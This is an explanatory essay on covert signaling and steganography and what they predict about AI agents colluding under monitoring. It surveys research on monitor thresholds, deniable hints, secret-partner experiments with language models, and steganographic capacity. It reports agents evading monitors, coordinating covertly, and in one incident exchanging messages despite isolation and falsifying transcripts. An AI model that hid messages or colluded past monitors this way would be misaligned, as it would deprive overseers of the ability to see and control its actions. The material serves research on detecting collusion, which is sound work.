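# Covert signaling under surveillance and what it predicts about AI collusion

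## People and AI agents who communicate under watch: the basic problem and its terms

The prisoners' problem is a thought experiment about communication under surveillance. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, set it out in 1983. Two accomplices are under arrest and will soon be in cells far apart. They want to plan an escape and may write to each other, but the warden's people carry the letters and the warden reads every one. If he finds a letter in cipher, he will put both of them in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

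Simmons had arms control in mind, where American and Soviet sensors in each other's nuclear sites might send home more information than a treaty allowed. The same model describes letter writers under wartime censorship, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that work in groups while people or other programs check their exchanges. In the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Christian Schroeder de Witt cast AI programs with a joint task as the prisoners and an overseer as the warden. Schroeder de Witt also warned against the common mistake of confusing this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two suspects each choose whether to betray the other. Simmons's prisoners have no conflict with each other and lack only a private way to communicate.

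In Simmons's version, the warden carries the letters because he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forged letter, or with a real one that he has altered. The prisoners expect this, and they will write only if each can check that a letter really comes from the other. Later retellings often leave out the forgery, and the warden only reads the letters. A warden who only reads messages is called passive, and one who also alters, delays or blocks them is called active. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, treats this distinction as one of the most important in the subject.

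American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. They deleted the X's in lovers' letters, shifted the hands of watches and reworded telegrams. Anderson relates that one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" This suggests that the choice of word had carried a message. If so, the censor disrupted a signal without knowing what it was, which is the main advantage of active censorship. The drawback is that innocent telegrams get reworded too.

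### Ciphers, hidden messages, private meanings and tacit coordination

A cipher scrambles a message so that an outsider cannot read it, but it does not hide that the message exists. Being caught sending an enciphered message can be enough to ruin the sender, as in Anderson's example of a soldier who exchanges enciphered mail with a hostile government. Steganography hides the existence of a message by placing it inside something that looks ordinary, called the cover text. The prisoners can use both by enciphering the plan and then hiding the result. Anderson shares the usual assumption that the warden knows the general method, so the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key.

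Some covert signals rely on what the listener already knows, with nothing hidden in the words themselves. In *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018) study information that its intended audience receives accurately and other listeners miss. One of their examples is the political "dog whistle", a phrase with one meaning for the general public and a narrower one for some listeners. Another is a joke that only people with certain background knowledge understand. A warden who suspects such a remark has little evidence against it, because the innocent reading is also plausible.

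In tacit coordination, the parties act together by watching each other's moves, without exchanging messages or making an agreement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes firms that cooperate in this way. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road might each keep its price high as long as the other does. A warden who read all the owners' letters would find no evidence of the coordination.

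A covert channel is any path for information that its owner did not intend for communication, such as a heating pipe that carries taps from cell to cell. The term refers to the path, not the message, so the taps may spell out a cipher or plain words.

### Models, agents and instances

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It can answer questions, write software or hold a conversation by repeatedly producing a likely next word. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. An agent is an AI model that has tools and a task and acts over many steps. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent can make plans, take actions on the web and delegate work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight.

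An operator can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each called an instance. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) distinguishes the knowledge in an agent's weights from the knowledge in the text it has received so far. Instances of one model differ only in the text, so they share everything in the weights before they communicate. This gives them more shared background than human accomplices start with.

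Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer, and an overseer can read it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with such reasoning to explain how roughly 1,200 agents came to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another.

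### What counts as collusion

Collusion is coordination between parties against the rules or interests of those they answer to. Motwani and colleagues define it similarly for AI, as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. They call it secret collusion when the agents also hide their communication with steganography.

Other definitions of collusion include more conditions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) starts from three listed by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023): a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the secrecy and the intention because the harm is the same without them. Rose and colleagues also drop the benefit because it is unclear whether a language model has coherent interests.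 Under their definition, agents collude if they communicate and then do something that the operator counts as harmful.

But observing another agent's past actions is enough to meet their requirement for communication, so two pricing programs that only watch each other would count as communicating, and what most economists call tacit collusion would become explicit. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), expect the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion to break down for AI in any case. Two agents' decisions can line up because a message passed between them or because the decisions have a common cause, and instances with the same weights have a common cause before they exchange any messages.

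The definition can leave out intention because the mechanism works without it. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective into a main goal and some conditions on how to reach it. Suppose honest work scores 10, collusion raises the score to 13, and detection subtracts 5. Open collusion then scores 8 and hidden collusion scores 13, so training that favours high scores will favour hidden collusion, even without any wish to deceive. If detection subtracted only 2, open collusion would score 11 and also beat honest work. A heavier penalty can therefore bring open collusion below honest work, but it doesn't change the score for hidden collusion.

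Collusion can also be hard to tell apart from cooperation that people want. When two agents plan deliveries for one company, "I'll take the eastern half" is good teamwork, but when they bid for rival companies, the same message is an agreement to divide the market. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. To judge behaviour suspicious, a watcher needs some idea of how honest, independent agents would have behaved, and for new uses of AI there may be no such baseline. Agents with shared training data or similar designs will also tend to act alike without colluding, so a watcher who treats every similarity as collusion will punish useful work.

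### How to score a monitor

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that examines agents' messages, actions or internal states for misconduct. It typically gives each case a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, and the share caught is the share of guilty cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, which makes monitors with different thresholds hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

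Suppose three guilty conversations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three guilty conversations and wrongly flags one of the three innocent ones. The guilty conversation scores higher in eight of the nine possible guilty-innocent pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

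If every score falls by half, perhaps because the agents have learned of the monitor and become more guarded, the order of the scores doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.89. But the highest guilty score is now 0.45, so the monitor catches nobody at the old threshold. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Das and colleagues (2026), who told colluding agents about the monitoring. The monitors' ranking largely held up, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. A high AUROC therefore means that a monitor tends to score guilty cases above innocent ones, but it is a poor guide to how well the monitor will perform in use.

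Monitoring is even harder when covert signaling is rare. If one conversation in a thousand contains it, a monitor that catches every such conversation and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest still raises about ten false alarms for each true one.

Repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm, because a monitor that looks again after every message has many chances to raise one by accident. Rose and colleagues propose a statistical remedy in which the monitor keeps a running tally of the evidence. The tally starts at 1 and does not grow on average as long as the agents are innocent. The monitor raises the alarm only when the tally reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. For a rate of 1 per cent, the tally has to reach 100. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 guarantees that the probability of an innocent group ever setting off the alarm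 is at most α, however often the monitor looks. The drawback is that real collusion takes longer to confirm.

### The colluders' tasks and the watcher's options

Simmons's prisoners already know each other, could agree on a key before their arrest, and want the same thing, so their only problem is passing a message. Most colluders start without these advantages and must also find a partner and keep the bargain.

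Finding a partner is dangerous because an approach to the wrong person can expose the whole scheme. Before partners can pass a message, they also need a shared way of encoding and decoding it, and Motwani and colleagues point out that they may have to settle on one without communicating. If they have no earlier agreement, each can try to guess which choice the other will find obvious. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point.

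Colluders must also keep to their bargain, because a company that has agreed to keep its price high can profit by quietly undercutting its partners. Idowu and colleagues note that stable collusion needs a way to detect such cheating and a credible way to punish it. Stable collusion is easier for a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's behaviour and face few newcomers.

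A watcher can attack at any of these points. Keeping partners in separate cells or on separate computers stops them from meeting. If they do exchange messages, the watcher can read or rewrite them. Authorities try to break the bargain by offering leniency, a reduced punishment for the first conspirator to confess, which gives each party reason to fear the others. Sealed bids also weaken the bargain, because a member of a bidding ring can undercut the rest and win before they notice. Even if the partners never sent a message, the watcher can study results with a screen, a statistical test for patterns in prices, bids or actions that honest conduct would rarely produce.

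The watcher of an AI agent can also look inside it with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. A monitor with a probe is still a passive warden. Motwani and colleagues also allow for active monitors, which insert messages into the agents' channels or change the agents' internal states directly.

Punishment, however, carries over poorly from companies to AI agents. A company is still the same company after it pays a fine, but an operator can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. Idowu and colleagues argue that the threat of sanctions loses its credibility unless agents keep a stable identity.

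### What the historical record leaves out

Much of the evidence on how these options fare comes from historical records, which are an unrepresentative sample. Censors' files contain only the codes that were discovered, and these were probably clumsier than the ones that weren't. Many of the codes that worked are known because the people who used them described them in memoirs and interviews once it was safe to do so. These witnesses are survivors, often speaking years after the events, and they have some reason to exaggerate how clever the code was and how easily the guards were fooled.

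Neither kind of source gives the number of attempts, so readers cannot work out from them what share of hidden messages got through. A long list of successful codes does not prove that censorship or isolation usually failed. A good account can establish that a particular trick got past a particular kind of surveillance at least once, and how the trick worked. It deserves more trust where the watchers' records and the colluders' own story agree.

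Computer logs fill only part of the gap. In one test environment that Rose and colleagues used, agents colluded without being told to, and they put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Logs can also be false. In the July 2026 incident, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

The telegram about the dead father is typical of the older material. Anderson gives no name, date or decoded message. The reply may have come from a puzzled relative or from a spy who had to choose between two code words.

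## Finding a partner while others listen

Someone who wants an accomplice must usually look among people who would refuse, some of whom would report the approach. The potential accomplice faces the same danger, so each may wait for the other to speak first. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) mentions a milder case, in which women in rural Texas who opposed Donald Trump met in secret to discuss politics because they feared that exposure would hurt their businesses and marriages. Such a group can form only if its members first recognise one another, but declaring their views openly would also alert the people they want to avoid.

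### When a covert signal beats an open one

Smaldino and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. Each person in the model has enough in common with a fraction s of the others to count as similar. An overt signal reaches a fraction R of the population, and each receiver learns whether the sender is similar. A covert signal reaches only a fraction r of the people similar to the sender, where r is less than R, and nobody else notices it. Receivers then like, dislike or feel neutral toward the sender.

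Suppose a newcomer moves to a village of 100 people, 10 of whom are similar to them. Each villager has a 0.8 chance (R) of receiving an open declaration, and each similar villager has a 0.5 chance (r) of receiving a covert signal. An open declaration would make the newcomer 8 friends and 72 enemies. A covert signal would make them 5 friends, and no enemies if the villagers are neutral towards people they know nothing about. Smaldino and colleagues call such villagers generous. Churlish villagers dislike anyone who has not shown similarity. If everyone in the village is churlish, a covert signal leaves the newcomer with 95 enemies and an open declaration leaves them with 92, so the covert signal loses its advantage.

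How much enemies matter depends on whether people can choose their partners. If they can, overt signals always do better in the model, because they help similar people find each other and avoid the rest. If partners are assigned at random, dislike makes the work harder, and covert signals do better as long as the share of churlish reactions stays below (1 − s)/(1 − s × r/R), which is 96 per cent in the village. An employee who cannot choose colleagues is close to this second situation, and so is an AI agent that an operator has placed in a team.

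Real life mixes the two situations. Smaldino and colleagues found that covert signals can take over when similar people are rare, dislike does a lot of harm, covert signals are hard to pick up, and people are not very good at pairing off with those they like. If similar people are common, covert signals do not take over even when dislike does more harm, because an open declaration offends few listeners. Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, therefore expect more covert signaling from "invisible" minorities, whose members seldom meet by chance.

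In the 2018 model, outsiders never detect a covert signal, and nobody can choose to stay silent. Smaldino and colleagues report that occasional detection would not change their results qualitatively, although it might make silence the best strategy. A later extension, *Dynamics of covert signaling* (2025), suggests that covert signals may not stay covert for long when outsiders gain by detecting group membership. "Let's go Brandon" began as a coded insult to Joe Biden but became an open one as more people learned what it meant. A watcher with a reason to learn the code can therefore hope that any fixed signal will eventually stop being covert.

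### A test with tweets from the 2020 election

Van der Does and colleagues tested the theory with tweets from the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They sampled 5,215 tweets from politically engaged accounts and recruited 1,992 raters from the far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right. A tweet was a candidate for the covert group if the far wing of its own side recognised its politics while moderates rated it as neutral. A tweet was overt if all four groups recognised its politics. The researchers then chose 20 covert and 20 overt tweets from each side.

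In the experiment, 481 participants each saw 40 tweets from their own political side and decided which to share with an audience of ten. They earned 1 cent for every audience member who liked most of the tweets they shared. For every member who disliked most of them, they lost half a cent in some rounds and a full cent in others. The audience contained one, four, six or nine outsiders. For about half the participants, the outsiders supported the other political side. For the rest, they were more radical or more moderate members of the participant's own side.

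When the number of political opponents rose from one to nine, participants shared 0.73 more covert tweets per round, adjusted for the total number shared (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99). They also shared 5.38 fewer tweets overall, mostly by dropping overt ones. The number of outsiders made no difference when they were on the participant's own side. Doubling the price of a dislike had no clear effect, perhaps because it changed a participant's possible earnings by only 20 cents.

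The covert tweets got through to opponents more often than the theory had assumed. Van der Does and colleagues estimated that overt tweets got through to 80 per cent of any audience, while covert ones got through to 60 per cent of allies and 50 per cent of opponents. With one opponent in an audience of ten and a full cent lost per dislike, overt signaling earns 0.8 × (9 − 1) = 6.4 cents and covert signaling earns 0.6 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.9 cents. The two earn the same amount with four opponents. With nine, overt signaling loses 6.4 cents and covert signaling loses 3.9, so silence would beat both, which fits the sharp drop in the number of tweets that participants shared.

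The result supports the theory's main prediction about audiences, but in an artificial setting. Participants chose from ready-made tweets and earned money for likes, so they may have cared more about the money than about being recognised by allies.

### Why a hint can be safer than an open offer

A signal of identity can tell two people that they are alike, but a colluder also has to make an offer. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, consider a driver who has run a red light and would like to bribe the police officer, but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. If the driver openly offers money, a corrupt officer will take it and let the driver go, but an honest one will make an arrest. The driver can instead hint, for example by asking whether there is some way to settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer will take the hint. An honest officer may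 also understand it but will have too little evidence for a bribery charge, so the driver just gets the ticket.

Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Silence costs the driver $200. An open offer costs 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5,000 = $2,525 on average, and a hint costs 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 200 = $125.

Hinting helps the driver only because corrupt and honest officers react to it differently. Pinker and colleagues first worked out a version in which both kinds of officer are equally likely to act on a remark, and that likelihood rises linearly with the remark's directness. In that version, hinting is never the best choice. With the same prices, the driver should offer the bribe openly if fewer than about 3 per cent of officers are honest ((200 − 50)/(5,000 − 50)), and otherwise say nothing.

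Honest officers have good reason to want more evidence, because innocent drivers sometimes make the same ambiguous remarks and a failed arrest can expose the officer to a charge of false arrest and the department to damages. A corrupt officer mainly worries that the driver may be part of a sting operation. A driver who is still unsure can also work up to the offer gradually, starting with an apology and becoming more direct only if the officer's reactions are encouraging.

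*What happens in vagueness* (Massenkoff, DeScioli and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning with people in an economic game. A schemer and an accomplice can take money from a third player only if both choose to. The schemer first sends the accomplice a message, and in some games a cop reads it too. When a cop was watching, schemers were more likely to send the message "Some things are better left unsaid", and it usually recruited the accomplice. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when a cop was watching and still recruited accomplices effectively.

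The payoffs help explain why a hint was enough. The schemer and the accomplice start with 40 points each. They end with 80 each if both take, but a player who takes alone ends with 30. If the accomplice believes that the schemer will take with probability p, taking is worth 80p + 30(1 − p) points and passing is worth 40, so taking is better when p exceeds 0.2.

### The gap between two thresholds

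In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) state the general condition for this kind of deniable coordination. Let E be how strongly a message, read in context, indicates a plan to collude. The partner acts if E is at least C, the coordination threshold, and the monitor punishes if E is at least D, the detection threshold. When C is lower than D, any message with C ≤ E < D recruits the partner and escapes punishment. Kaushik and colleagues call this range the Blackstone band, after the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

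In an example with invented numbers, the partner acts once the probability that a speaker is a colluder reaches 20 per cent, and the monitor acts at 90 per cent. One colleague in ten is a colluder, so the odds of guilt start at 1 to 9. Colluders make a certain remark six times as often as innocent colleagues do, so hearing it raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. That is high enough for the partner to act but far too low for the monitor. If colluders made the remark only 1.5 times as often, the probability would be about 14 per cent and the partner would not act either.

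The monitor could close the gap by acting at 20 per cent, but then four out of five people flagged at that level would be innocent. It could also combine evidence over a conversation. If the colluder makes two separate six-to-one remarks, the odds rise to 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. A third raises them to 216 to 9, or 96 per cent, and the monitor acts. Each further hint therefore increases the colluder's risk, provided that the monitor retains what it has read and weighs each remark correctly.

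The condition allows the monitor to fail in two ways. It may miss the signal, as outsiders do in Smaldino and colleagues' model, or it may understand the signal but lack grounds to act, like the honest police officer. To find out which happens with AI, Kaushik and colleagues had language models play the game that Massenkoff and colleagues had designed for people. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cop could deduct up to 35 points from the schemer, based only on the message.

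With the cop present, AI accomplices who received the same vague message that Massenkoff and colleagues had used chose to take 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Without a message, they did so only 40 to 56 per cent of the time. Across 21 vague phrasings, the AI cops identified an attempt to collude in 81 to 99 per cent of their written explanations, depending on the model. But Claude imposed the maximum deduction for only 3 per cent of vague messages, Gemini for 46 per cent and GPT-5.1 for 51 per cent. All three always imposed it for an open proposal.

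Claude's restraint was the closest to that of human cops, and its explanations usually mentioned that the schemer could deny the meaning. A cop that held back for this reason had already understood the hint, so better reading would not have helped. A stricter rule about when to punish would have made hinting less rewarding, but it could not have removed the incentive in this game, because a successful schemer keeps 80 − 35 = 45 points even after the maximum deduction, more than the 40 from passing. Operators of real AI systems don't face this limit on punishment, because they can shut an agent down.

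The AI schemers were worse at writing a good hint than at choosing one from a menu. With the cop present, only 17 of 50 GPT-5.1 schemers intended to take, and just one of them wrote an indirect message. Claude and Gemini improved with practice, but GPT-5.1 barely did. Over 50 rounds in which the schemer saw each deduction and the accomplice's choice, Claude averaged 59.2 points a round, compared with 46.8 in single games, and Gemini averaged 56.8, compared with 44.7. The instructions told schemers to look for wording that drew small deductions and still recruited the accomplice, so the gains measure how well they pursued an assigned goal. The gains also give operators a reason not to show agents their monitor scores.

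### Two secret partners among three, five or seven agents

In the economic game, the schemer knows who the accomplice is. Kaushik and colleagues removed that advantage in their main experiment. They placed three, five or seven agents in a simulated work chat at a small software company to discuss an ordinary engineering project. Two of the agents, chosen at random, were secret partners, but neither knew who its partner was or whether it had one. Each learned from its prompt that it had a hidden role, that any number of the others might share it, and that a monitor was reading every message.

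The agents had up to 15 rounds, with one public message each per round. At any point, a secret partner could make one private, irreversible choice, either naming another agent as its partner or declaring that it had none. A trial succeeded only if the two secret partners named each other, which Kaushik and colleagues call a handshake. If both picked a name at random in a group of three, each would be right half the time, and they would succeed in a quarter of trials. In a group of N agents, the chance is 1/(N − 1)².

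Kaushik and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of model, group size and instructions. The guided instructions advised the secret partners to signal in ways that suited the task and that they could plausibly deny. The unguided instructions gave them the same role and goal but no advice on how to signal. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Instructions and group size | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Random naming |
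|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, 3 agents | 70.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Unguided, 5 agents | 43.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Unguided, 7 agents | 36.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Guided, 3 agents | 93.3 | 90.0 | 43.3 | 25.0 |
| Guided, 5 agents | 56.7 | 83.3 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| Guided, 7 agents | 60.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Without guidance, Gemini did far better than chance, while Claude and GPT-5.1 failed in all 90 of their trials. Their private notes suggest that Claude often held back because of the risk of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for its partner to reveal itself. With guidance, Claude matched or beat Gemini in the larger groups, so it had the ability but had not used it. A safety test without guidance would have raised no concerns about Claude, and a small change to the prompt would have reversed that result.

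These success rates should be discounted somewhat, because an agent looking for its secret partner may name a colleague too readily. Kaushik and colleagues checked this with groups of three that contained only one agent with the hidden role, where the right answer was that it had no partner. Unguided Gemini got this right in 14 of 30 trials, guided Gemini in 18, guided Claude in 8 and guided GPT-5.1 in 6. Eager naming cannot by itself explain a success rate of 90 per cent, since random naming would yield 25 per cent. In the experiment a wrong name only lost the trial, but elsewhere an agent that mistakes an innocent colleague for a partner may expose itself.

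The innocent agents also posed little danger to the secret partners. They were told to flag suspicious behaviour, and a trial would have failed if they had flagged a secret partner, but they never flagged one. A workplace with alert informers would be a harder test.

Kaushik and colleagues tested 36 combinations of monitor and agent condition, and in 31 of them the monitor caught fewer than half of the successful handshakes. Each combination used a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent agents. Some monitors scored each message alone, some kept notes as the conversation went on, and others read the whole transcript at the end. For unguided Gemini, the nine monitors caught between 17 and 45 per cent of successful handshakes, with AUROCs from 0.52, which is close to chance, to 0.70. These figures are based on only 45 successful handshakes, so differences of a few points between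 monitors mean little.

Even with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a chat with five innocent agents has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false accusation, if errors are independent. An operator who wanted fewer false accusations would have to raise the threshold and would catch even fewer handshakes.

Even with access to the full conversation, monitors missed most handshakes between unguided agents. Gemini, monitoring Gemini agents, caught 82 per cent of handshakes when the agents had guidance but only 22 per cent when they did not. With Claude as the monitor, the figures were 78 and 38 per cent. The guided agents sometimes used arbitrary conventions that never appeared in the unguided trials, which may have made their handshakes easier to spot. Tests in which researchers tell agents how to signal may therefore overstate how well monitors detect covert signaling.

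Kaushik and colleagues then described the signaling strategies to the monitors, drawing only on trials other than the ones under examination. This helped most consistently when the monitor kept notes, as would be expected if hints accumulate. Even so, the informed monitors caught only 27 to 54 per cent of unguided handshakes. Unlike steganography, these exchanges need no hidden message, because their meaning depends on who responds and how. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes comparing a partner's response with that of an outsider in the same position, but the method does not cover codes carried by meaning.

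## Hiding a message in ordinary text: the mathematics and the tests on language models

Hints can bring two partners together, but they are a poor way to pass on a password or a list of names, which the recipient cannot guess. To send those, the partners have to hide a message in ordinary text. Mathematicians have worked out how much they can hide before a careful monitor notices, and researchers have begun to test how well language models can hide messages.

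### The missile count and the subliminal channel

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, describes a field of 1,000 silos, only some of which would hold a missile. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), trucks would keep moving 100 missiles and some dummy loads between the silos so that the Soviets would not know which silos to attack. A sealed sensor in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile". The Soviets would build the sensor's cipher unit, which would add a digital signature to each report, a number computed from the report with a secret key. The Soviets could use the signature to check that a report was genuine, and the Americans could not forge one.

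The Americans had to be sure that the reports contained nothing else. Ten extra bits would have been enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because ten bits can represent 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Simmons realised that a report could carry extra information and still pass the obvious check, in which the Americans would decrypt it and confirm that it contained only the expected text.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives a simple example in which every report has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host country decrypts whichever one arrives and finds what it expected. The receiver, who knows the secret keys, can also work out which form the sensor chose, and that choice conveys one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host country can read the messages in full and still not detect the channel.

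In this version, hidden bits weaken the protection against forgery. With 16 bits of protection, a forger who guesses succeeds once in 2^16 = 65,536 attempts. Each hidden bit doubles the number of encrypted messages that the receiver will accept, so with four hidden bits the forger succeeds once in 4,096. Newer signature schemes soon removed this trade-off. About a third of each signed message served neither as text nor as protection, and Simmons showed that a hidden message could fill that space. By 1998 the most popular schemes had room for perhaps a couple of hundred hidden bits.

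The United States never used the missile scheme. Simmons blamed the high cost, and the National Security Agency thought the channel would have been easy to close in practice. The story depends heavily on what Simmons remembered twenty years later, and a reader of ScienceBlogs has questioned whether the missiles were Minutemen.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a way to close such channels with an active warden. The warden, who could be the host country, stands between sender and receiver and mixes fresh random numbers into the exchange. The receiver can still verify that the message is genuine, but the sender no longer controls the choices that would carry a secret. The sender can still convey one bit by breaking off the exchange, but the warden will notice. This works because a signature has an exact mathematical form, so the warden can change the numbers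 without damaging their function. A warden can paraphrase ordinary prose, which has no such form, but Motwani and colleagues point out that a message may survive in the meaning.

### How much a monitor must miss

A writer can express the same thing in many ways, and someone who uses this freedom to carry a message will usually change how often certain words or phrases occur. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a model first presented in 1998, treats the monitor's job as a statistical test between two explanations of a text. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The relative entropy between them is

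D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Cachin calls a method of hiding secure to degree e if D is at most e bits. A monitor that never accuses an innocent sender must then miss at least a fraction 2^(−e) of the guilty ones.

Suppose that half of a spy's letters look exactly like innocent letters, while the other half contain a word that no innocent person would write. For every innocent-looking letter, Q(x) is half of P(x), so the logarithm is 1 and D is 1 bit. A monitor that never accuses the innocent can act only on that word, so it misses half of the spy's letters, which is the minimum that the formula gives.

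Most monitors accept some false alarms, and Cachin's bound covers them too. If a is the false-positive rate and b the share of guilty cases that the monitor misses, then

a × log₂(a/(1 − b)) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/b) ≤ e.

When e is 1 bit, allowing a false-positive rate of 5 per cent lowers the minimum share of misses from 50 to about 40 per cent. When e is only 0.001 bits, a monitor with the same false-positive rate will catch fewer than 6 per cent of guilty cases, hardly better than the 5 per cent it would catch by flagging cases at random.

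But colluders rarely send just one message, and the relative entropies of independent messages add up. After 1,000 messages at 0.001 bits each, the total is 1 bit, and a monitor that never accuses the innocent still misses at least half the cases. After 10,000 messages, the total is 10 bits, and the guaranteed minimum share of missed cases falls to 2^(−10), or about one in 1,000.

A monitor can miss more cases than this minimum, and a bad one can miss them all. However, Stein's lemma shows that over a long series of independent messages, the best possible test improves at close to the rate this minimum allows. Cachin measured the security of a series by its average per message, but Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) objects that the total can grow without limit even when the average shrinks towards zero. The total matters more for a monitor that keeps old messages and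 judges them together.

The best test also requires the monitor to know P and Q, and Cachin warned that the whole analysis depends on an accurate model of innocent messages. A one-time pad is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. A message encrypted with one looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly secure by this measure if innocent senders also send random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

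In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can know what an AI model's written reasoning would look like if it hid nothing, so P is unknown. They instead measure hiding by comparing how much the text helps different readers with a task. If it helps one reader much more than another who cannot decode it, it probably contains something the second reader missed. A watcher can measure this difference without a sample of honest reasoning, but needs a reader who can decode the text and a task on which the hidden content would help.

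### The square-root law

Colluders who know that evidence accumulates can choose to hide less in each message as their traffic grows. Suppose a sender has 10,000 places to hide something, and each is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 in innocent traffic. Innocent traffic will then contain about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If the hidden message raises the expected number by 25, or half a standard deviation, a monitor will find the change hard to tell from chance.

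With 1,000,000 places, the standard deviation is 500, so the sender can raise the number of ones by 250 at the same risk of detection. The sender can therefore hide only ten times as much in a hundred times the traffic. Hiding at the original rate would raise the number of ones by 2,500, or five standard deviations, and the monitor would almost certainly notice.

Cachin's measure gives the same result. If m is the length of the hidden message and n the number of places, each place departs from its innocent probability by an amount proportional to m/n. The relative entropy per place is proportional to the square of that, m²/n², so the total over n places is proportional to m²/n. The total stays constant only if m grows with the square root of n. In the example, it is about 0.18 bits for each of the two cautious senders and 18 bits for the greedy one.

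Ker's *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) states the law formally for this kind of traffic. If the hidden message grows faster than the square root of n, a monitor can become arbitrarily accurate once n is large enough. If the message grows more slowly, every monitor eventually becomes useless. Filler, Ker and Fridrich's *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to traffic in which each element depends on the one before. Ker also reports that the detectors of the time followed the law when he and his colleagues tested them on digital images, and that under mild conditions it holds when the sender spreads a message over many separate files.

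The law assumes that hiding is imperfect, so every change leaves some statistical trace. Filler, Ker and Fridrich consider this realistic for complex material such as digital images, because neither the sender nor the warden knows exactly how innocent examples vary. If the hiding is perfect, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the traffic. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) therefore recommends treating the law with caution. It attributes the conflicting results in the literature mainly to disagreement over which methods of hiding are realistic.

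Where the law applies, a monitor that combines evidence from all of two agents' messages will eventually detect them if they hide a fixed number of bits in each message, even if no single message looks suspicious. But Ker listed good ways of combining such evidence as an open problem, and a monitor that scores each message without keeping the evidence doesn't gain this advantage.

### Hiding without a statistical trace

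*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide a message without any trace in any kind of text whose probabilities the sender knows exactly. The sender first enciphers the message with a secret key, so that it looks like a series of fair coin tosses to anyone without the key. The sender then turns the tosses into text using a table of probabilities, which mathematicians call a coupling. The table has a row for every possible series of tosses and a column for every possible text. Each row must add up to the probability of that series, and each column to the probability that an innocent sender would write that text.

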